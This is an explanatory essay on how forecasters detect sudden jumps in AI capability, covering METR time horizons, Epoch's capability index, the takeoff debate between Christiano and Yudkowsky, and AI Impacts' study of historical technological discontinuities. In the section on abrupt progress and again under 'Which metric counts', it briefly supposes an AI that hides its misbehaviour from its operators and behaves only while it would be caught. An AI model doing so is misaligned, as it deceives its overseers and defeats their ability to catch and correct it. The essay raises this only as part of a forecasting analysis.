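# Detecting sudden changes in AI capability that forecasters' models miss

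## Standing models and the kinds of sudden change

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Researchers, AI companies, governments and users of prediction platforms make these estimates, which inform decisions about regulation, security and investment. Forecasters rely mostly on test results. When a developer releases a new model, evaluators test it on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and forecasters compare the scores with what they expected.

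Forecasters' expectations rest on a standing model, which is the assumption they hold, before new evidence arrives, about how capability grows. They might assume a constant gain each year, for example. Forecasters need such a model because a score is high or low only relative to an expectation. But the model can also lead them to ignore, discount or reinterpret results that do not fit it, so they may be late to notice a change in the pace of progress.

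### Two yardsticks

Much of the argument about pace turns on two measures. The first is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To construct it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, from picking out the right file in three seconds to speeding up a trading program over eight hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. Then they ran each AI model on each task about eight times and fitted a curve:

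probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ is one half, so the model has an even chance of success. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds and its o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes.

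A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though it is often misread as the time a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies widely between tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

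The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks of differing difficulty, 41 of them in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index describes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

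Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A statistical fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

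Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images. The simplification still works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

Neither fit uses release dates. A trend appears only when somebody plots the results against time and draws a line through them, and the standing model determines which line they draw.

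### Common standing models

Forecasters usually model the ECI as a straight line, with the same number of points gained every year. They usually model the time horizon as exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimated at 207 days for the period from 2019 to early 2025. The two models can be equivalent. Epoch AI, in its *FAQ*, equates a doubling of the time horizon with roughly 5 ECI points, at least when the index was launched. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase in the horizon.

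Some forecasters expect faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, for instance because AI systems speed up AI research. The extreme case is a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which approaches infinity at the date t₀. Epoch AI fitted it as one of eight candidate curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Others expect an S-curve, in which growth accelerates at first and later flattens towards a ceiling. METR does not fit S-curves to its data, reasoning that growth in the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing. The left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the record so far, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

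Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* shows how a forecaster uses a standing model. When she made her forecast for the end of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by then. Because the recent pace might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at around 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

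### Kinds of change

Four different things can make progress look sudden, and they call for different responses from a forecaster.

A level jump is a one-off gain far above trend, after which progress continues at its old rate. If an index that rises 14 points a year jumps 10 points in a single release and then returns to 14 a year, it stays 10 points above its old trend line.

A slope break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Its size is the slope ratio, the rate after the chosen date divided by the rate before it, so a doubling of the rate has a slope ratio of 2. Slope breaks are hard to detect when they happen because the gap between actual progress and the old trend line starts at zero and widens from there.

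With growing curvature, the rate of progress rises gradually, say from 14 points one year to 17 the next and 20 the year after, so the change has no single date. Fitting two straight lines to such a record will still produce a corner at some date, even though no sudden change happened then, because a two-line fit always has a corner.

Smooth progress can also cause a sudden change when it crosses a practical threshold. Suppose a firm has a job that takes a programmer eight hours, and will hand it to an AI agent only once the agent succeeds more often than not. If the agent's time horizon (the length of task it can complete half the time) doubles steadily every seven months, it will still pass eight hours in some particular month. The firm will then change its practice abruptly, even though the horizon has stayed on trend.

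Real episodes can mix these. Epoch AI's best-fitting description of the acceleration of 2024, for example, combines a level jump with a steeper slope.

### Why one benchmark can leap while the index stays on trend

Threshold effects are common on single benchmarks, and the ECI formula shows why. In its *Methodology* for the index, Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same 10-point rise in capability therefore nearly triples the ARC-AGI score but adds 20 percentage points to the WeirdML score. At 14 points a year, that rise would take between eight and nine months, with no acceleration.

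The slope reflects how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. *a benchmark is a sensor* notes that a test with questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive within a narrow band of capability and nearly useless outside it. A score near 0% or 100% can therefore stay flat even when the pace of progress changes.

Specialisation is another cause. A developer can make one benchmark leap by training a model heavily on the skill it tests, while an index that draws on dozens of tests barely moves. The leap is real but limited to that skill. For someone worried about a particular skill, such as finding flaws in computer systems, that leap may matter most, and an index that stays on trend offers little reassurance.

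The time horizon can also make a modest gain in ability look like a jump. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look equally large on the chart.

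### One score, several explanations

In this invented example, the best score on an index has been rising by 14 points a year, and a new model scores 5 points above the trend line. Those 5 points are a little over a third of a year's progress, so the model is about four months ahead of the trend.

A level jump of 5 points could explain this, and so could a slope break. If the rate doubled from 14 to 28 points a year four months ago, the faster growth would have added about 4.7 points by now. Random measurement error could also explain it. Only later scores can distinguish these explanations.

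| Time since the new model | Expected gap over the old line: luck | Level jump | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 3 months | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 months | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 12 months | 0 | 5 | 19 |

More testing of the same model can help rule out luck, but it cannot distinguish the jump from the doubled rate, because both predict the same score for that model. Distinguishing them requires testing other models, either later ones or ones the developer has not released.

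Something like this happened in late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data about the company's internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He granted that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single step at the release of Claude Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. He argued that this explanation no longer fit once the internal models were included, and that the rate itself had risen. Outsiders can check this only in part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

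### How forecasters filter

A forecaster can protect a standing model by choosing a metric that agrees with it. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration on three measures of capability and none on WeirdML. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI has grown far more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks predict. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how an AI model's score on the ECI shifts when only software or only mathematics benchmarks count. A forecaster can have good reasons to prefer any of these measures. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, which may make it a cleaner test or an unrepresentative one. The choice becomes filtering when the forecaster picks a measure because it preserves the old trend.

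Dismissing outliers is harder to judge, because it is often correct. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of an upper limit on its ability, and that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Cotra read the same estimate as a sign that she had been too conservative. Extending the old seven-month doubling from Opus 4.5 gives a little over 6 hours, which lies inside the interval, so Lee's caution was reasonable for that one reading. It would be less reasonable to dismiss a long run of high readings one at a time. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that errors are highly correlated between models because all of them face the same tasks, so five high readings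 are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

Refitting the trend after the fact is a less noticeable way to hide a missed forecast. Suppose five models arrive at half-year intervals, again with invented scores. The first four lie exactly on a line rising 14 points a year, and the fifth lands 5 points above it. An ordinary least-squares line through all five rises 16 points a year and passes just 2 points below the newest model, so a forecaster who looks only at the new chart will see a model roughly on trend. Updating the line is fine as long as the forecaster records that the old one missed. The ECI needs particular care here because Epoch AI re-estimates all scores together as results come in, so past values can shift slightly.

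Finally, a forecaster may miss a change by not looking, or by relying on a measure that can no longer register gains. METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. In May 2026 it also warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its next major update, came in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the months between, a forecaster who relied only on METR's time-horizon chart could easily have concluded from the lack of new readings that nothing important had happened.

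### False alarms and delay

Forecasters cannot fix filtering by treating every high score as a sudden change. Any method for detecting change, whether a formal test or a forecaster's rule of thumb, makes two kinds of error, measured by its false alarm rate and its detection delay. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without a real change in which the method reports one. The detection delay is the time between a real change and the method's report of it.

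The invented index shows how the two conflict. Suppose that scores scatter around the trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that six new models appear in a year. One forecaster declares a change whenever a model scores more than 3 points above the trend. In a year when nothing has changed, each model has a 16% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is about 65%. A more cautious forecaster sets the threshold at 6 points, which lowers the chance to about 2% per model and 13% for the year.

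If the rate doubles, the gap over the old line widens by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, so on average it reaches 3 points after two and a half months and 6 points after five. The cautious forecaster has a fifth as many false alarms but takes twice as long to detect a real change. Requiring two high scores in a row instead of one would have a similar effect, because the forecaster would have to wait for a second model.

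Telling a slope break from a level jump takes even longer. In the earlier example, the predictions of the two explanations differ by about 3 points after three months, which is no more than the ordinary scatter, and by about 7 points after six months.

Better measurement reduces the trade-off between false alarms and delay. If more tasks or repeated runs halved the scatter to 1.5 points, the 3-point rule would have the low false alarm rate of the 6-point rule and keep its shorter delay. If the data can't be improved, a forecaster has to decide whether false alarms or delays do more harm. A company deciding whether to tighten security before its next training run might accept several false alarms to detect a change two months sooner, but an economist revising a ten-year projection probably would not.

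## The arguments for gradual and for abrupt progress

The amount of evidence a forecaster should require before declaring a sudden change depends partly on how common such changes are. Researchers were arguing about how common they are well before there was much data on AI capabilities.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over the gradual side, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, and he and Yudkowsky argued in several sessions of written chat in 2021. They use "takeoff" for the period in which AI's influence grows from minor to overwhelming. They disagree mostly about what comes before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can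 match people across most kinds of work. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano said he expected weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expects the world to look fairly ordinary until shortly before AGI.

### The case for gradual progress

Hanson expected AI to advance through many separate improvements, most of them useful in only one field, with rivals never far behind the leader. Such progress can still be rapid. In a growth model he published in 2001, machines first take over the jobs where their advantage is greatest, and later most of the others. The economy grows at 4.3% a year before machines become widespread and at about 40% afterwards, because growth then follows improvements in computing. Hanson also thought that the first human-level machines would be digital copies of human brains, which looks less likely now, but Christiano's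 version of the argument does not depend on that assumption.

Christiano (2018) observed in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build something, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. So before there is an AI that can transform the world in months, there should be one that can transform it in years. He also argued that if it is worth raising a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform it, since the investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

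The argument holds only if many people are working on the same goal and the worse version is nearly as good. Improvements then tend to be small because developers have already made the easy large ones. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is a small-scale example. Entrants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate innovations, which changed nearly every part of the model. On average, each innovation made training about 14% faster.

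Gradual progress can still be extremely fast. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano described AI systems that make the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would mathematically fit into two years (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 months) without a single jump. Physical limits would end the series early, but a forecast that assumed a constant doubling time would be badly wrong long before then.

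### The four-year test

Christiano proposed a test to separate the two views, and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has also examined it. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output has been growing at roughly 3 to 4% a year, which doubles it about every 20 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, so people would notice something extraordinary before output doubled in a single year.

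*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI progress may barely show up in economic output until AI is already superintelligent. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI can replace human labour completely, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year and stands at 100 when world output begins its first one-year doubling. If AI output triples every year, world output is about 90 four years before that point, 197 at that point and 394 a year later. World output more than doubled in the four years before the one-year doubling began, so takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the three figures are 89, 149 and 297. World output then grew by only about 67% in the preceding four years, so takeoff counts as fast.

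AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases. The test therefore measures how fast AI output grows relative to the rest of the economy, and a "fast" result would not show that capability had jumped. Such a result would still matter to a government, which would have had much less warning. In his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view, raised his probability of a fast takeoff on his own test from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

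### The case for abrupt progress

Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar and the two lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet humans build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees do nothing comparable. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit each other, and the resulting abilities also extended to physics, which had played no part in that selection. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to the design of a mind can sometimes produce a very wide range of skills at once. He had already used the evolutionary record in this way in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, to set a minimum for how much ability further investment in a mind can produce.

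Christiano answered that evolution did not optimise for the ability to design reactors. He argued that progress is usually smooth on whatever a process optimises but can be very uneven on everything else. Developers are deliberately trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily than the ability to design reactors did. Yudkowsky replied that what evolution optimised for does not matter, because the example shows what kinds of minds are possible, and a developer could come across the same kind of design. He granted that the training method behind current AI models may follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

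Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky can conclude much more from the human example alone, because it is a single case. Christiano has explained why it might not apply to AI, but that is not evidence that AI progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky has shown that a jump is possible, but not that developers are likely to encounter one.

Another argument for abrupt progress is that current AI may lack an essential component. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues in *Foom and Doom* (2025) that today's language models will not become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, that nobody has yet worked out. He thinks that once such a system can do anything impressive, very little further research will be needed to make it superintelligent. If he is right, even a perfectly measured trend in language models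 would give no warning, because it would not include the systems that become superintelligent.

Yudkowsky disputed Christiano's first condition, that many people are working on the same goal. He argued that even in large fields, often almost no one is pursuing the approach that proves decisive. Companies were spending billions on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, but no other team of similar size and computing power was building anything like it. He used the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for such facts, which people could discover but few believe or act on.

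But a new approach need not cause a jump in performance. Cars were a new kind of transport, yet around 1910 they were only slightly better than horses. New technologies often start out worse than the old ones and then overtake them by a small margin, so the best available performance rises smoothly even though the design has changed completely. Byrnes's scenario would require the new approach to look unimpressive until it was nearly finished.

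Yudkowsky also argues that smooth improvement in a technology can have abrupt consequences. An AI that could hide 95% of its misbehaviour from its operators would have good reason to behave, since they would catch the rest. A small gain in skill that let it hide everything would remove that reason and could completely change its conduct. Regulation could have a similar effect on the economy. If AI cuts the time needed to design a vaccine to a day but approval takes as long as before, little will change for patients or in economic statistics. Yudkowsky therefore expects growth in world output to stay near its usual rate until an AI can bypass such obstacles altogether.

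### AI Impacts' replies

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines eleven arguments for a jump and finds none convincing, though it calls the question open. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Single advances equal to more than ten years of progress appear to be rare in technology generally, so it looks for reasons to expect AI to be an exception.

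AI Impacts' reply to the human example goes a step beyond Christiano's. It suggests that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets a group accumulate what its members learn. To be persuaded, AI Impacts would want to know which mental abilities are far stronger in a single human than in a single ape, and whether evolution had been selecting for them. It also questions the idea that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. People have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps, so supporting the argument would require evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

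Its most interesting reply is about thresholds. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second, and that current guns manage 100. Competing manufacturers who know this will pay up to nearly a hundred times the cost of an ordinary gun to reach 500. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but the gun is also far more expensive, so value for money, the measure people care about, barely moves. AI Impacts concedes that this is mostly theory, although nuclear weapons fit it fairly well. The argument also requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is. If its location is one of Thiel's secrets, nobody spends the extra money beforehand, and the first to cross it gets the full benefit.

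Several of the other arguments get shorter answers.

| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' reply | What would strengthen the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly larger brains seem to bring large gains, so more hardware might too | Developers would already be using far more hardware if it paid so well | Evidence on how brain size relates to particular skills |
| One finished system can be copied cheaply and in huge numbers | The copies replace software that was only slightly worse | A separate jump that copying could amplify |
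| The first AGI might start out at a high level | Any important new ability would also show up as a jump in some older, broader measure | Historical cases of valuable technologies that started high |
| An AI that matches people at every skill a job needs will far exceed them at some | This happens whenever one process replaces another, and people can use partial tools in the meantime | A pattern of such jumps that researchers had overlooked |
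| Overtaking humans is a threshold in itself | People differ widely in skill, and AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks | Evidence that the range of human ability is narrow |

Many of these replies argue that the supposed cause of a jump is common in technology but large jumps are rare, so the cause seldom produces them. This is reasonable if researchers have searched history thoroughly, but AI Impacts allows that it may have missed some jumps. The reply about copying has another weakness, because it assumes that slightly worse software is already in wide use. That is true of audio players, AI Impacts' own example, but the two sides disagree about whether it will be true of AGI.

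### AI that speeds up AI research

A feedback loop could make a smooth trend accelerate even if no component is missing. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a loop in which early AI tools speed up AI research slightly, better ones speed it up more, and systems near human level could eventually do the vast majority of the work. The later stages would then take much less time than a forecaster would expect from the earlier ones. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson told the company's staff that he considered such a significant acceleration a real possibility.

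AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are everywhere and rarely become strong enough to dominate. A small calculation shows what "strong enough" means. Suppose each improvement to AI helps researchers find further improvements worth r times as much. An initial gain of 1 then leads to

total gain = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), as long as r is below 1

When r is 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky made this point with nuclear reactors, where r is the number of new fissions that each fission causes. Values of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to very different results. Christiano had argued that AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap between the two could be days.

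The reactor comparison leaves out how long each round takes. When r is 1.001, gains grow by 0.1% per round and take almost 700 rounds to double. A reactor gets through that many rounds very quickly, but if a round of AI research takes a week, 700 rounds take more than 13 years. For AI progress to explode, the rounds would have to become much shorter or r would have to rise well above 1, such as to 1.5, where gains would double in under two rounds. So a sudden change remains possible, but r passing 1 would not cause one by itself.

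The usual objection to an explosion is that research also needs computing power, and cleverer researchers don't automatically have more chips. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time thinking and programming and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, a 100-day project takes 55 days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if thinking and programming took no time, research would only go twice as fast. Defenders of the feedback argument can answer that better researchers also waste less computing power. If AI also halved the length of the experiments, the project would take 30 days, and research would go 3.3 times as fast.

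A bottleneck of this kind could rule out an explosion but still allow a sudden increase in the rate of progress that would be important for forecasters to detect. If capability gains kept pace with research, the 1.8-fold speed-up would raise a trend of 14 index points a year to about 25. Direct measures of research automation might reveal the speed-up sooner than capability scores, which reflect it only after new models come out.

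Christiano accepted that bottlenecks matter and said he would be wrong if human gatekeepers permanently set the pace of research. He also said his view could allow a very sudden change if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and later change their minds, because years of unused potential could then take effect at once.

### Predictions and a bet

In 2021, Christiano expected coding assistants to improve in small steps from a poor start, and to speed up programming a great deal before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that revenue from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, would quickly reach a starting level below $10 million a year and then double annually. More generally, he expected AI to pass slowly through the range of human skill on many tasks while investment grew enormous. The sudden appearance of a product worth $100 billion a year would be strong evidence against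 his view, and so would an AI that transformed the world while the economy still looked normal.

Yudkowsky committed to less. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and most programmers adopted it. He did name some events he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years before AI ends the world, and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. World economic growth of 10% in one year, if AI had clearly caused it, would also look to him like the start of Christiano's scenario, though it would not contradict his own. An overwhelmingly powerful AI that arrived without warning would prove him right, but too late for anyone to use the evidence.

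A forecaster who thinks the future is hard to predict can still be tested if he states probabilities. Christiano suggested comparing forecasts on a batch of surprising events. If Yudkowsky gave each of five independent events a 20% chance and Christiano gave each 5%, and none happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of about 2.4. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.

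The two eventually found one event they clearly disagreed about: whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 2, while the lack of one would favour Christiano's by only about 1.1. Christiano also said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from about 30% to 50%.

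Christiano lost the bet and confirmed it. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result reveals little about progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the medal was not evidence of a sudden jump in capability. Christiano had also warned beforehand that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

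### Which metric counts

Each side accuses the other of choosing measures to suit its conclusion. Yudkowsky complains that someone can always find a smooth curve after the event, once they know what to plot. Defenders of the gradual view argue that many supposed jumps occur on measures nobody was trying to improve. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns in the world, which would jump if one rich person took an interest in them.

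Both complaints have some force, as a rough calculation shows. If a genuine jump occurs and there are 20 independent measures of it, each with a 20% chance of looking smooth anyway, the chance that at least one looks smooth is 99%. If nothing unusual happens, but each measure has a 5% chance of showing a jump because of noise or a change of fashion, the chance of at least one apparent jump is 64%. Real measures overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but anyone who picks a measure afterwards can support either view.

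The debaters' own examples show how much depends on the choice.

| Advance | Measure on which it looks abrupt | Measure on which it looks gradual, or may do |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Playing strength by date | Playing strength by research spending |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | Destruction per dollar |
| The Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War | Height reached by the shell | Military value |
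| Olympiad gold in 2025 | Medal won or not | Difficulty of the problems solved |

Christiano had no spending data for Go. He expected the progress curve to look unremarkable after adjusting for the move from lone programmers to a large, well-funded laboratory, though he said this was closer to a prediction than an explanation. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of one of the 2021 discussions, uses the Paris Gun to distinguish features, which are good to have but capture only part of a technology's value, from measures of the value itself. The gun sent shells over 40 kilometres up, six times the previous record, but did little for the German war effort. Features are easier to push far ahead of trend, and AI benchmarks often resemble features more than measures of value.

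Participants in that discussion disagreed about whether nuclear weapons were a useful precedent for AI. Rob Bensinger argued that physics "doesn't care" about human ideas of what is impactful, so someone trying to foresee the first atomic bomb should have studied chain reactions and ignored the history of steam engines. Rohin Shah agreed that there had been good reason to expect a jump with the bomb, because it relied on entirely new physics. He saw nothing similar in AI, and suspected that Yudkowsky regarded general intelligence as different in kind from what neural networks do. No choice of metric could have settled this disagreement, because it was about how intelligence works.

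Yudkowsky's charge that smooth measures can be identified only in hindsight is much weaker when forecasters choose the measure in advance. Christiano told him that if the charge were true, many of the lines people draw beforehand should break, and offered to bet on them one at a time. Proponents of gradual progress have sometimes failed to choose their measure in advance. For instance, the progress in radio that AI Impacts describes looks smooth on a double-exponential curve, but Shah admitted that he would never have picked that curve before seeing the data.

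The objection that nobody was trying to improve a measure can also become an excuse, since after any jump someone can say that too few people had been working on the problem. Christiano avoided this with the Olympiad by pointing out in advance that investment was low. But if, as he argues, progress is smooth only where developers push for it, abilities that emerge as side effects, including dangerous ones, could change abruptly even while the main benchmarks stay on trend. One such ability is hiding misbehaviour from operators, which no developer sets out to improve.

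## Jumps in the history of other technologies

Many of AI Impacts' replies rely on the claim that large jumps are rare in technology generally. The evidence comes from its own historical study, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept extending until 2020. They wanted to know how often technologies have jumped in the past, and to use that base rate as a starting point for judging how likely AI is to do so.

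### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. Then they looked for data on anything a candidate should have affected. For a new cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, that might be the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day or the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton. They left out measures that nobody cared about, and often gave up on a suggestion for lack of data. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or only partly examined.

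For each new data point, usually a record, the researchers estimated how fast progress had been until then. They assumed either a straight line or exponential growth, and took the average rate between the last record and an earlier one that they chose by judgement. If two records in a row came far ahead of the trend, they started a new, faster trend at the third. The size of a jump is then

jump in years = (gain since the last record ÷ past rate) − years since the last record

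For an exponential trend, the gain and the rate are in logarithms.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how a jump can be measured in years of earlier progress. Ships had held the speed record until then, and their best average speed rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 26.06 knots in 1909, or about 0.22 knots a year. John Alcock and Arthur Brown's converted bomber averaged 106 knots, 80 knots faster than the best ship. Ships would have needed 361 years to gain that much at their old rate. Subtracting the almost ten years since the last record gives a jump of 351 years.

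AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least 10 years of earlier progress and large if it equals at least 100. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend, rather than with a few scattered observations.

### What the search found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas (the paper also gives the number of trends as 37). It found 63 events that put at least one measure ten or more years ahead of its trend. Ten were large and robust. Five were moderate and robust: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, some pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. The other 48 were unremarkable because the trends they departed from were too sparse or irregular.

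The table lists the ten large jumps. Its last column gives the size of each jump, recalculated from AI Impacts' data on the assumption that earlier progress had been exponential.

| Event | Measure | AI Impacts' figure, in years | With exponential past growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | 400 | 400 |
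| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 60 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 101 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 | 7,000 |
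| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing, military | 500 | 28 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | 33 |

AI Impacts assumed a straight line for seven of the ten jumps. If growth is assumed to be exponential instead, five of those seven shrink to less than a century and the transatlantic flight barely exceeds one, though all ten are still jumps of more than a decade. AI Impacts thought the straight lines fitted better, but AI forecasters usually model the time horizon as exponential, so the last column is closer to how they would score a surprise.

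The Great Eastern nearly drops off the list when measured against a third type of curve. The size of Royal Navy ships had been roughly following a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve then failed completely, since nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

### Four cases

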